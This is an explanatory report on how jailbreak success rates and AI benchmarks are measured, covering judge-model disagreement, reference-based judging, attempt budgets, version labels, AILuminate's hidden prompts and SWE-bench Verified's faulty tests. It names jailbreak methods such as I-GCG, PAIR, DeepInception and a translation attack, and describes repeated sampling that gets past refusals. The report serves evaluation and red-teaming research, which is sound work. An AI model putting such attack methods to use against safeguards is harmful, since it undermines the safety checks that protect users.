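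On the HarmBench answers, backward inference was conservative, understating the success rate by 9 to 25 points. It was clearly the closest method to the actual rate only when Qwen was the judge. With Gemma, the plain judge was about equally close, and with Ministral, even the list of refusal phrases was closer, although its rate was 19 points too high. Replacing Ministral with Gemma would have raised the reported rate from 20% to 36% on identical answers. Anchors are therefore still needed when the judge model changes, even if the judgement is broken into smaller steps.

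The rubric's scores varied less between judge models on this set, but they were all much too low. This may be because of how the researchers used the rubric. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* ran the same rubric with a 27-billion-parameter model that had been modified not to refuse harmful material. It reached F1 scores of 0.90 and 0.85 on two collections of answers, compared with 0.21 to 0.35 in the game's tests. The answers were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that small judge models handled the rubric badly. Nobody has compared the game with the rubric using a strong judge model.

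### The spread that fell from 82 points to 12

The third test measured how much the reported success rate of an attack depends on the choice of judge model. For I-GCG, which adds computer-optimised strings of text to a request, the plain judge gave a success rate of 6% with Qwen and 88% with Gemma, a spread of 82 points. The spread was 28 points with the rubric and 12 points with the game, where rates ranged from 36% to 48%.

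The game also had the smallest spread of the three methods on PAIR and two other attacks, at 16 to 28 points, so research teams using different judge models would get more similar results.

However, each rate comes from only 50 attempts, so a rate near 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The judge models also graded different answers, because the researchers reran each attack for each judge model and used that model to guide it. Some of the spread may therefore come from differences between attack runs. Nobody labelled these answers by hand, so the test doesn't show which rates were right. The rates could also be similar because all three models missed the same kinds of success.

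### Checking the answer against a reference

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed another way to catch answers that are harmful but off topic. Their method, FJAR, gives the judge a reference for each request, with a list of keywords and a summary of what a useful answer must contain. For the coin trick, the keywords might be "coin", "vanish" and "hand", and the required content would be the pretended transfer, the hidden coin and the misdirection.

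The judge first checks whether the answer is a refusal. It then uses the keywords to check whether the answer is on topic, and the required content to check whether it is detailed enough and correct. It labels an answer that fails a check as rejective, irrelevant, unhelpful or incorrect, and one that passes all four as successful. These labels show why an attack failed. For example, most failures of the more heavily disguised attacks were unhelpful or irrelevant answers rather than refusals.

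The researchers tested FJAR on 200 harmful requests, with five attacks and four chatbots. Averaged over the 20 combinations, these were the attack success rates:

| Who or what judged the answers | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 11% |
| FJAR | 10% |
| The same judge model without the reference | 19% |
| GPT-4 judge | 39% |

FJAR was within 3.5 points of the human rate for every combination. The reference made much of the difference, since removing it nearly doubled the reported rate. But the published results compare only totals, so they can't show whether FJAR and the human labellers agreed on individual answers. FJAR also used a much stronger judge model, GPT-5-mini, than the game did, and Davis and colleagues didn't include it in their tests.

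The two methods also measure different things. If the chatbot confidently explained the coin trick but got the method wrong, the reconstruction would still match the customer's request, so the game would count it as a success. FJAR would mark the answer incorrect. HarmBench and StrongREJECT differ in the same way, so switching between the game and FJAR would also change what the score means.

References also need maintenance. A language model writes them and may get facts wrong or leave out a valid method, so an attack that obtained a correct answer by an unlisted method might count as a failure. For real harmful requests, the references contain dangerous information, which makes them harder to publish and check. The game doesn't require such information, so it is easier to apply to new requests.

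### When one model performs every step

In the game's tests, the same model reconstructed the request, wrote the decoys and made the comparisons, with each step in a separate call. During the comparisons, the model saw the reconstruction but not the answer, so an opening "Certainly" in the answer couldn't influence it directly.

This separation also means the later steps can't correct a misreading in the first. Suppose the chatbot answers the customer with "Use a French drop", the name of a common way to make a coin vanish. One model might know the term, but another might not and could reconstruct a request about something else. All five comparisons would use that reconstruction, so the majority vote wouldn't correct the error.

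Evidence from related tasks suggests that using a second model can help, but only if it is good enough. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) detected invented facts by reconstructing the question from the answer several times. On Llama-2-7B's answers about film casts, balanced accuracy was 0.750 when Llama-2-7B reconstructed the questions itself and 0.813 when three models did. On GPT-3's answers, the same three models did worse than GPT-3 alone (0.699 against 0.739), probably because the other two were weaker.

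Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviews of 30 pieces of code and text with 150 planted errors. Two reviews in fresh sessions by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. When a different model did one of the two reviews, the pair found 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its independence. Starting a fresh session had no clear benefit on its own, which suggests that making separate calls in the game may not make its steps very independent.

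Using a different model doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even two different kinds of judge tended to make errors on the same items. If every model misunderstands an answer in the same way, the reconstruction, decoys and comparisons can all agree and still lead to the wrong verdict. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) makes the general point that a consistency check can't detect shared errors that don't contradict one another.

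Davis and colleagues didn't test the game with different models for different steps. A company with human-labelled answers could test this by changing only the model that writes the reconstructions and checking which verdicts improve. The test should include answers the game marked as failures, since most of the game's mistakes on HarmBench were among those answers.

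## Separate version numbers for attacks and judges

A company that replaces a plain judge with the reconstruction game will probably get different attack success rates from the same answers. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the success rate can depend on the judge and on the number of tries. They ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests. Three judges scored the answers: a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a Qwen3-30B model that followed the StrongREJECT rubric.

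### Eight attacks under three judges

The translation attack from the first section had a success rate of 96.0% with keyword matching, 62.7% with the classifier and 2.7% with the LLM judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks with keyword matching and the classifier, but last with the LLM judge.

The classifier was sometimes stricter than the LLM judge. It gave DeepInception, another of the attacks, a success rate of 0%, while the LLM judge gave it 37.3%. The attack that the LLM judge ranked first, at 52.7%, scored only 6.7% with the classifier.

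The three models, by contrast, ranked in the same order under every judge when their scores were averaged over the eight attacks. Vicuna was the easiest to attack and Llama 2 the hardest, but the size of the gap depended on the judge. Vicuna's average was about twice Llama 2's with the first two judges and nearly five times as high with the LLM judge.

Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of these differences is statistically significant. They ran the full comparison only once, and nobody checked the LLM judge against independent human labels. Qwen3-30B also helped run two of the attacks it later judged. Small differences between attacks therefore mean little, but chance can't explain a gap as large as the translation attack's.

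### What more tries do to a score

Changing the number and arrangement of tries reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, even though the LLM judge scored both comparisons. In the main comparison, an attack called rewriting could draw up to 25 replies per request across five separate searches, while DeepInception got one. The researchers then allowed each attack up to five replies and limited rewriting to a single search.

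| | Original set-up | Revised set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 64% | 16% |
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |

The revised set-up isn't necessarily fairer. Rewriting needs extra model calls to prepare its prompts, so equal numbers of replies don't mean equal amounts of computation. Rewriting also lost four of its five starting points, and the experiment can't separate how much of its fall came from that loss and how much from having fewer replies.

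If each try independently has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If every request had a 1% chance of success per try, each would have a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Real requests vary in difficulty. If half had a 2% chance per try and the other half never worked, the average would still be 1%, but only 42% would succeed within 90 tries.

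Asking repeatedly can succeed even without an attack. When Llama 2 gave one reply to each of the 50 unmodified requests, all three judges reported no successes. When it gave 100 replies to each, the success rate was 100% with keyword matching, 80% with the classifier and 50% with the LLM judge. One author read the replies informally and estimated the rate at about 42%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar with the requests from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each unmodified request 50 times to Llama 2 at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in that comparison had reached 88% in about as many tries, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new attack should have to beat plain requests repeated the same number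 of times.

More tries also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, as with Best-of-N in the jailbreak audit, so a judge that is accurate enough for one try may not be accurate enough for 50.

The name of an attack doesn't identify its settings either. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested variants of two attack families. In both, the most successful variant failed on some prompts that other variants could jailbreak. A company that fixed only the weaknesses found by the best variant could remain vulnerable to the other variants.

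### Splitting a change in score between attacks and judge

Suppose the company from the earlier sections updated its attack set over the summer as well as its judge. The chatbot is the same, but the score has gone from 30% in spring to 35% in autumn. Scoring both attack sets with both judges gives four numbers:

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old attack set | 30% | 22% |
| New attack set | 41% | 35% |

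The headline rise of 5 points combines two larger changes. With the old attacks, switching to the new judge lowers the score by 8 points, and the new attacks then raise it by 13. If the company makes the changes in the other order, the new attacks raise the score by 11 points and the new judge then lowers it by 6. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the rise came from the attacks.

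The order matters because the old judge shrinks any true difference to 75% of its size and the new one to 85%. The four numbers fit the spring and autumn judges from the first section if the true success rate rose from 20% to about 35%. A true rise of 15 points would look like 11 with the old judge and 13 with the new one. The company could average the two orders and report +12 for the attacks and −7 for the judge, but publishing all four numbers is more informative.

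If the company had one version number and raised it from 1 to 2 in autumn, readers would know not to compare 30% with 35%, but they wouldn't know whether the attacks, the judge or both had changed. With separate numbers, they could see that both had changed and look for the two missing scores.

To fill in the top right of the table, the company needs the chatbot's saved replies to the old attacks, so that the new judge can score them. To fill in the bottom left, it needs a working copy of the old judge, with the same rubric, settings and threshold. If the vendor has retired that judge, the company can't get the bottom-left score and can only calculate the change in the first order.

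Rescoring saved replies with a new judge can give misleading results if the old judge decided when to stop. Suppose an attack may try five times but stops at the first success. If the old judge flags the third reply, the chatbot never generates the fourth and fifth. If the new judge doesn't count the third reply as a success, it has no later replies to score, even though one of them might have worked. Rescoring would then make the attack's success rate under the new judge too low. Drawing the same number of replies for every request avoids this problem but requires more calls to the chatbot.

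If the chatbot had changed too, a full comparison would need eight scores instead of four. Evaluators would have to run the old chatbot on the new attacks, because its saved replies to earlier attacks can't substitute for new ones.

### A grid from real tests

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI models work on their own, filled in a similar grid when it updated its main measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR had expanded its tests from 170 tasks to 228 and moved from its own software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran three models on every combination of tasks and software, with these estimates in minutes:

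| | Old tasks, old software | Old tasks, new software | New tasks, old software | New tasks, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, changing the software first subtracts 16 minutes, and the new tasks then add 41. Changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and the new software then adds 3. The software therefore seems to hurt o3 or help it slightly, depending on which change comes first. For GPT-4o, either change alone would account for most of the drop.

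These estimates are uncertain. For example, the interval for o3's 78 minutes runs from 39 to 150. But when METR compared results task by task on the old tasks, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old software, so the software probably did affect their scores. METR attributes most of the overall change in its estimates to the new tasks and random variation.

The update also made progress look faster. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while those of two early GPT-4 models fell by 35% and 57%. For models released since 2023, the measure's estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

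### What Inspect Evals' version numbers cover

Inspect Evals is a library of more than 200 ready-made tests for the Inspect software. It began in 2024 with contributions from the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains it, according to the page for the library's November release, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

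Since February 2026, each test in Inspect Evals has had a version of the form N-X, such as 3-A. Under the project's *Task Versioning* rules, N goes up when a change could make the same model score differently, such as new data, different scoring, reworded prompts or a bug fix that affects results. X goes up when a change could break the commands people use to run the test, such as renaming an option. The two parts change independently, and neither ever returns to an earlier value.

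MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on Kaggle machine-learning competitions, moved from version 3-A to 4-B on 26 February 2026. The maintainers raised the time limit to six minutes, which could improve scores, and added processor and memory options, which changed how people could run the test. If GPT-4o was tested on 3-A and GPT-5 on 4-B, some or all of GPT-5's advantage might come from the extra time.

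To compare models across versions, Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* suggests either rerunning GPT-4o on version 4-B or reinstalling version 3-A and running GPT-5 on it. Rerunning old models puts every score on the corrected test, but it requires a full run per model and works only while those models are available. Reinstalling the old version keeps earlier scores useful, but the test still has its known faults.

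Freezing may also become impossible. MLE-bench has dropped two competitions because people can no longer accept their rules on Kaggle, so new users can't run the earliest versions in full.

In an example from Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, GPT-4o beats the median competition score 45.5% of the time on version 3-A and 59.1% on version 4-B. The guide attributes the difference to the longer time limit. That is plausible, but each figure has a standard error of more than 10 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the difference. A new version number means only that scores may differ, and evaluators need a large enough test to find out whether they do.

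N also combines changes that a jailbreak benchmark needs to number separately. Inspect Evals' *MLE-bench* went from version 2 to version 7 between 16 February and 21 April 2026. The five changes included a dropped competition, the new time limit and a different default agent. Someone comparing a version 2 score with a version 7 score has to read the change log to learn whether the tasks, the scoring or the tested system changed.

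Some important choices don't appear in the version. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT* lets users choose the jailbreak method and the judge model when they run the test. Two groups could use different attacks and judges and both correctly report version 2-A. The library's guide says that results with the same N are comparable, but that can be true only if the options also match.

The library as a whole has another version number. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* classifies a fix to a test's scoring as a "patch", the smallest kind of release. If a report cites only the library's number, a change that invalidates comparisons could therefore look trivial.

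### How ROSE identifies its judge

*ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which grades systems that turn ordinary questions into database queries, includes the judge's version in the name of each score. The tag "o3-2504" means the judge was OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. The researchers commit to using one judge model for everyone over a given period, and when they replace it, they keep old scores under their old tags.

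A new model can replace the current judge only if it beats it on four measures, using 585 answers that human experts have checked: accuracy, Cohen's kappa, F1 and a correlation coefficient. The other two main candidates, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, did not qualify. Their kappas with the experts were 0.70 and 0.64, compared with 0.80 for o3.

The rule is less strict than it sounds because all four measures are calculated from the same counts of right and wrong verdicts. A candidate that corrected one of o3's mistakes and agreed with it on every other answer would score better on all four. Requiring a minimum improvement would prevent replacements based on such small differences. The 585 answers also exclude every case on which two experts disagreed, so a judge could pass the test and still handle borderline answers badly.

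Switching to a better judge can make old and new scores incomparable. On 322 of the expert-checked answers, o3 rejected 26 that the experts accepted and accepted 3 that they rejected, so its success rate for those answers is about 7 points too low. A judge that always agreed with the experts would raise the rate by about 7 points even if the systems that wrote the queries had not improved. The version tags would at least show readers that the judge had changed.

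The ROSE tag covers only the judge model, not its prompts or the test questions, and a vendor may change a hosted model without changing its name. Inspect Evals' version number covers the test but may not reflect the choice of judge, so a jailbreak benchmark needs both kinds of label.

### The minimum record

A published tag can be as short as "attacks 2, judge 3, labels 1" if it leads to a full record. The record should contain at least these seven things:

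| Part | What to save |
|---|---|
| Attack set | Every prompt, plus the code, settings and helper models that produced it |
| Attempt budget | The maximum number of replies per request, the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping |
| System settings | The exact model release, hidden instructions, temperature and length limit |
| Judge model | The exact release, its settings and the software used to reach it |
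| Rubric | The full instructions and the code that turns the judge's reply into a score |
| Threshold | The cut-off for success and the scale it applies to |
| Human-label batch | Which replies people labelled, when, and with what instructions |

All the replies, including those the attack discarded, should be saved with this record, in order and with every verdict. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a longer list, though they don't claim to have all of it for their own study. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

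The threshold needs its own entry because the same cut-off can mean different things on different scales. The published StrongREJECT method converts its two ratings from a 1-to-5 scale to a 0-to-1 scale, and Nguyen and colleagues count anything above 0.5 as a success. The Inspect Evals version describes a score that runs up to 5. On that scale, any reply that isn't a refusal scores at least 1, so a cut-off of 0.5 would count every non-refusal as a success. An earlier write-up of the eight-attack study left out the conversion, and the researchers say this part of their code still needs checking.

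The exact model release matters for a similar reason. Pei and colleagues found that DAIL-SQL, a system built on GPT-4, scored 55.6%, while GPT-4 alone scored 66.5%. But DAIL-SQL's public results came from an older release of GPT-4 than the one the researchers ran alone, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that DAIL-SQL made GPT-4 worse.

Missing settings also make results hard to reproduce. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how the Inspect Evals maintainers checked that new tests came within 5% of published results. Larger differences were fairly common, because the original researchers often hadn't published details such as temperature.

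### Whether many versions leave too little to compare

Three attack sets and three judges make nine combinations, so a benchmark that had tested 20 chatbots might have only two or three scores for each combination. MLE-bench's N rose five times in about nine weeks, so groups that tested models a month apart would often have no version in common.

Leaving out the labels wouldn't make those scores comparable. Perspective's users had no version numbers, and some unknowingly compared scores from different versions. But version numbers can also discourage valid comparisons. Inspect Evals' published results for *CyberSecEval 4* are from version 1-A, although the test is now at 2-B. The change affected how users shuffle the questions, which probably matters little if a model answers all of them. Someone who ignored the results because of the new number might miss a valid comparison.

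Separate version numbers allow some comparisons that a single number would rule out. If two scores share an attack set and differ only in the judge, the new judge can score the old replies without anyone running the old chatbot again. Rescoring 20 chatbots with 3,000 replies each would take 60,000 judgements, which would cost about $100 at the prices in Li's monitoring study. Saving every reply also makes it possible to compare scores based on different numbers of attempts, because a company that repeats each request 25 times can calculate the success rate for one, five or 25 tries.

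Maintainers can also update a benchmark less often. They can collect minor changes into one release and keep the same judge for a fixed period, as ROSE does, while correcting serious faults immediately. Before each release, they can run several systems on both versions to see whether the scores change. These comparisons add work, and Abbas and colleagues report that repeating manual checks after every update already creates substantial overhead. They propose a shared database of trusted results so that organisations don't each have to repeat the same runs.

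A new attack set is harder to handle than a new judge because old chatbots have to answer the new prompts. The best time to collect those answers is before the vendor withdraws the chatbots. METR ran its new tasks on o1-preview and an early version of GPT-4, using the old software, while both models were still available.

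## AILuminate and SWE-bench Verified: replacing test items or retiring the test

Test prompts become less useful over time, either because systems improve or because developers have trained on them. The owner of a benchmark can then replace those prompts or retire the whole test. The safety benchmark AILuminate has a plan to replace prompts continuously. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was a repaired version of an older test. OpenAI led the repair, but stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

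### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of AI companies and academics. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm, hate and privacy. The chatbot replies once to each prompt. Some prompts request harmful material directly, and others use simple tricks, such as saying the user is a safety researcher. None imitate an expert attacker who adapts to refusals.

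MLCommons drew AILuminate's practice and official sets, each with 12,000 prompts, at random from the same pool. Developers can request the whole practice set, but only a tenth of it is public. The official set, which determines the grades, is secret. If a chatbot does much better on the practice set than on the official one, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice prompts. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

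A panel of language models decides whether each reply breaks the rules. MLCommons keeps the models and the method of combining their verdicts secret. A developer with a copy of the panel could block every reply the panel would flag and get a perfect score, even if the chatbot wasn't perfectly safe.

The grade depends on the share of replies that the panel marks as violations. For every grade except the highest, MLCommons compares that share with a reference score. This is the worse score of the two safest open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

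| Grade | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference score |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference score |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference score |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference score |

A chatbot's AILuminate grade can fall even if its replies stay the same. A chatbot that breaks the rules in 2% of replies gets a Good when the reference score is 1.5%. If better open models bring the reference score down to 0.8%, the same chatbot gets a Fair. MLCommons wants the standard to rise in this way. It requires anyone who publishes a grade to state the benchmark version and to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

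### What is known about the panel's accuracy

MLCommons hired two companies to label replies from several AI systems to practice prompts. Three people labelled each reply, and the majority decided its label. MLCommons trained judges on these labels and used a small number of human ratings to check the panel of judges. But the paper's text doesn't report how often the panel agreed with people or give error rates, so readers can't correct the scores for the panel's mistakes.

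Ghosh and colleagues designed the panel to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms, which they say are more common than missed violations. They argue that these false alarms affect the grades much less than they otherwise would, because the reference score contains the same false alarms.

That is only partly true. Suppose the panel catches every violation but also flags 1% of safe replies. A chatbot that breaks the rules 3% of the time, compared with 1% for the reference, should get a Poor. The panel would report about 4% and 2%, so the chatbot would get a Fair. False alarms pull the ratio of the two rates towards 1, which makes bad chatbots look better and good ones look worse. They would also prevent any chatbot from getting an Excellent, since even a perfectly safe one would score 1%.

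The paper also contradicts itself. Its appendix is a questionnaire about possible faults in the benchmark, and one answer is that the panel reliably has a low false-alarm rate. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell which statement is right.

### When a prompt stops separating systems

Item response theory, which exam boards use to analyse test questions, can show which prompts still distinguish between systems. In a common version, the chance that a system responds safely to a prompt is:

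P(safe reply) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's overall safety, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is the prompt's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of a safe response rises as θ passes b. Analysts estimate all three from a table of which systems handled which prompts safely.

A prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2 would separate two early chatbots with safety levels of −1 and 1 well. Suppose that a few years later, the leading chatbots have levels of 3 and 5. They differ as much as the early pair did, but both almost always respond safely to the prompt. A reserve prompt with a difficulty of 4 would separate them.

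| Chance of a safe reply | Early chatbots (−1 and 1) | Later chatbots (3 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, difficulty 0 | 12% and 88% | 99.8% and over 99.9% |
| Reserve prompt, difficulty 4 | Under 0.1% and 0.2% | 12% and 88% |

The old prompt is too easy for the newer chatbots, but it isn't faulty. If safer systems did worse on a prompt than less safe ones, its estimated discrimination would be negative, which would suggest an ambiguous prompt or a judge that misgrades good replies. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, released in September 2026, applies item response theory to find out which abilities individual benchmark questions measure.

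Item response theory can also connect old and new versions of a benchmark. If enough prompts appear in both, analysts can put all the systems on one safety scale, much as exam boards do with anchor questions. But a change of judge could look like a change in the prompts' difficulty, so analysts have to keep the same judge or check the new one separately.

The method may have too little data on a safety benchmark. Suppose 20 chatbots each break the rules on 1% of prompts. If the violations were independent, no chatbot would break the rules on about 82% of the prompts. Some of those prompts would be stale and others might reveal violations in the next unsafe release, but the results would be the same for both kinds. Testing more systems, including weaker ones, or drawing several replies per prompt would help.

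### The plan for continuous upkeep

In April 2026, MLCommons announced the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System. It plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between systems, that nearly every system passes them, or that they have begun to duplicate one another. After each change, it would recalculate the balance of hazards, difficulty and language across the whole set, and contributors would then write prompts to fill any gaps. Contractors wrote the prompts for version 1.0, but volunteers and members of the public could contribute to the new system after qualifying.

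Qualified people would review cases where the judge is unsure, for example because a prompt is ambiguous or depends on cultural context. MLCommons also plans to report the "ground truth density" for each hazard, which is the share of prompts that qualified people have validated. This would be more informative than a general assurance that people were involved. But it covers only prompts, so people would still have to label recent replies, as in the jailbreak audits.

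Replacing prompts also changes the scores. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rules on 10 of the 12,000 official prompts, a rate of 0.08%, and is graded Excellent. If MLCommons then removes 4,000 prompts that no system ever fails, the same 10 violations become 0.125% of the total, and the chatbot loses that grade. The other grades would not change, because they depend on a reference score that would rise by the same proportion. Adding harder prompts could change them, because those prompts could affect the chatbot and the reference models differently.

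Much of this was still a plan in 2026, though the hidden prompts, reserve sets and automatic judging already existed. By late 2025, MLCommons was publishing results in French and developing Chinese and Hindi versions. In April 2026, it said it would build the first parts of the upkeep system that year and describe the selection criteria in a later paper. The announcement includes no cut-off for retiring a prompt, no target for human review and no results from a completed replacement cycle.

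### What a longevity score of 75 means

MLCommons supports its case with BenchRisk, which rates how well benchmarks guard against misleading their users. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways they could fail and 196 possible safeguards. BenchRisk scores five things, including longevity, on which AILuminate got 75 out of 100. The next best, the private version of a reasoning test called ARC-AGI, got 52, and RealToxicityPrompts, the benchmark built on Perspective, got 0. MLCommons gives the median longevity score as 5, but the rounded scores in the published table have a median of 5.5.

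The scores reflect expert judgement about risks and safeguards. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their systems to it. McGregor and colleagues gave this risk a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1. They judged that AILuminate makes it 70% less likely by not allowing testing on demand. The risk therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.24, and the difference, 0.56 points, is added to AILuminate's total, which BenchRisk then converts to a scale of 0 to 100.

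A high score therefore means that a benchmark has adopted measures that should make it last, but it doesn't show whether they work. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly AI systems had improved on seven benchmarks, and ARC-AGI's private version had lasted longest. They say the sample is "far too small" to draw conclusions, and AILuminate was too new to have shown any longevity.

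MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but six of its eleven authors also worked on the AILuminate paper. The BenchRisk table discloses this overlap. The questionnaire in AILuminate's appendix was an early version of BenchRisk, so AILuminate's makers had worked through many of the criteria before the ratings came out.

BenchRisk also accepts benchmark makers' claims without requiring evidence. AILuminate's contradictory statements about false alarms show the weakness of that approach. Even well-informed raters can disagree about which safeguards a benchmark has. When five BenchRisk authors separately rated the bias benchmark BBQ, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 safeguards. Their multi-rater kappa was 0.53.

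Despite these problems, the large gap between AILuminate and most of the other benchmarks probably reflects a real difference in practice. AILuminate keeps its official question set private, while most of the others publish theirs.

### How much depends on the judge

Replacing the prompts can't fix a score that depends mainly on the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) measured how much different choices contribute to the uncertainty of an average safety rating. Four chatbots responded to 36 AILuminate demonstration prompts, and three judges scored the 141 usable replies using several wordings of the judging instructions. MLCommons paid Messing's salary for the work.

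| Source of uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|
| Some judges are stricter overall | 43.8% |
| Replies vary within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges differ on particular replies | 16.7% |
| Judges react differently to the wording of the instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The three sources that involve the judge make up about 73% of the total. Their share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was left out, so a single unusual judge doesn't explain the result. The judges disagreed mostly about a small number of borderline replies, since 94% of all ratings were "safe".

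These percentages come from one small experiment. They don't measure the error in the official AILuminate grades, because those grades come from thousands of hidden prompts and a different judging system. They also don't show which judge was right.

Messing estimates that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using every combination in the experiment would cost 120 times as much as the basic design and cut the error by only about 5% more.

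The distinction between the first and third rows of the table matters for the upkeep plan. Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance to differences in the judges' overall strictness and 16.7% to disagreement over particular replies, for a total of about 61%. In its April announcement, however, MLCommons cites Messing as showing that disagreement over particular items accounts for 44% to 61% of the variance, and uses this to argue for sending difficult items to people. Human review of those items would help with the disagreement over particular replies, but the larger differences in strictness call for calibrating the judges against human labels or averaging several of them.

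Messing also reports that since version 1.2, AILuminate has used a single judge that always gives the same verdict on the same reply. This makes scores easier to repeat, but they now depend on how strict that one judge is. MLCommons could measure the effect of the switch by scoring saved replies with both the old panel and the new judge.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

SWE-bench Verified uses software tests as its judge. Each problem is a real bug report or feature request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system sees the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests taken from the original repair. Some tests check the new behaviour, and others check that everything else still works. The tests don't become stricter or more lenient, as an AI judge can when its vendor updates the model, but a faulty test can give the same wrong result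 every time.

SWE-bench Verified began as an attempt to correct such mistakes. In the original SWE-bench of 2023, some tests rejected correct fixes and some problem descriptions left out necessary information. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of its problems, with three people checking each one, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 that passed. Many AI companies then used this set to report progress.

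By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) asked whether the models or the problems were holding scores back. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

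- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a working fix that used another name would fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description hadn't requested. In one case, the original repair had fixed three faults, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

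The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that were difficult for o3. OpenAI found faults in about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and some of the unaudited problems may also be faulty. A perfect programmer who failed only those 82 would score about 84%, just 3 points above the best score at the time.

Some models could pass faulty problems because their training data included the original fixes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for this on every problem. Each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Gemini did so when given only a problem's ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems this affected for each model, so the effect on scores is unknown.

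The two faults made each other worse. One Django problem required an "edit_only" parameter that its description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release history that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1, and added it. A model that programmed better but lacked that memory could have failed. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory of the original repairs rather than better programming.

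The tests also accepted fixes that weren't good enough. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed, and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers also care about things that tests don't measure, such as readable code, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the fix didn't work.

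Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems contained errors, well below the 16% OpenAI found in its partial audit. An earlier Epoch AI review by Brand and Denain rated the risk of contamination as high.

Epoch AI's page also shows that scores can change even when the problems and tests don't. In February 2026, the group upgraded the tools and working environment it gives to models and raised their token limits. Scores rose significantly. It changed the version number to 2.0.0, retested important models and removed older scores from its default chart. Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 problems, because the rest don't run reliably on its system. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, so two scores labeled "SWE-bench Verified" may cover different problems.

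### A replacement with the same faults

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249.

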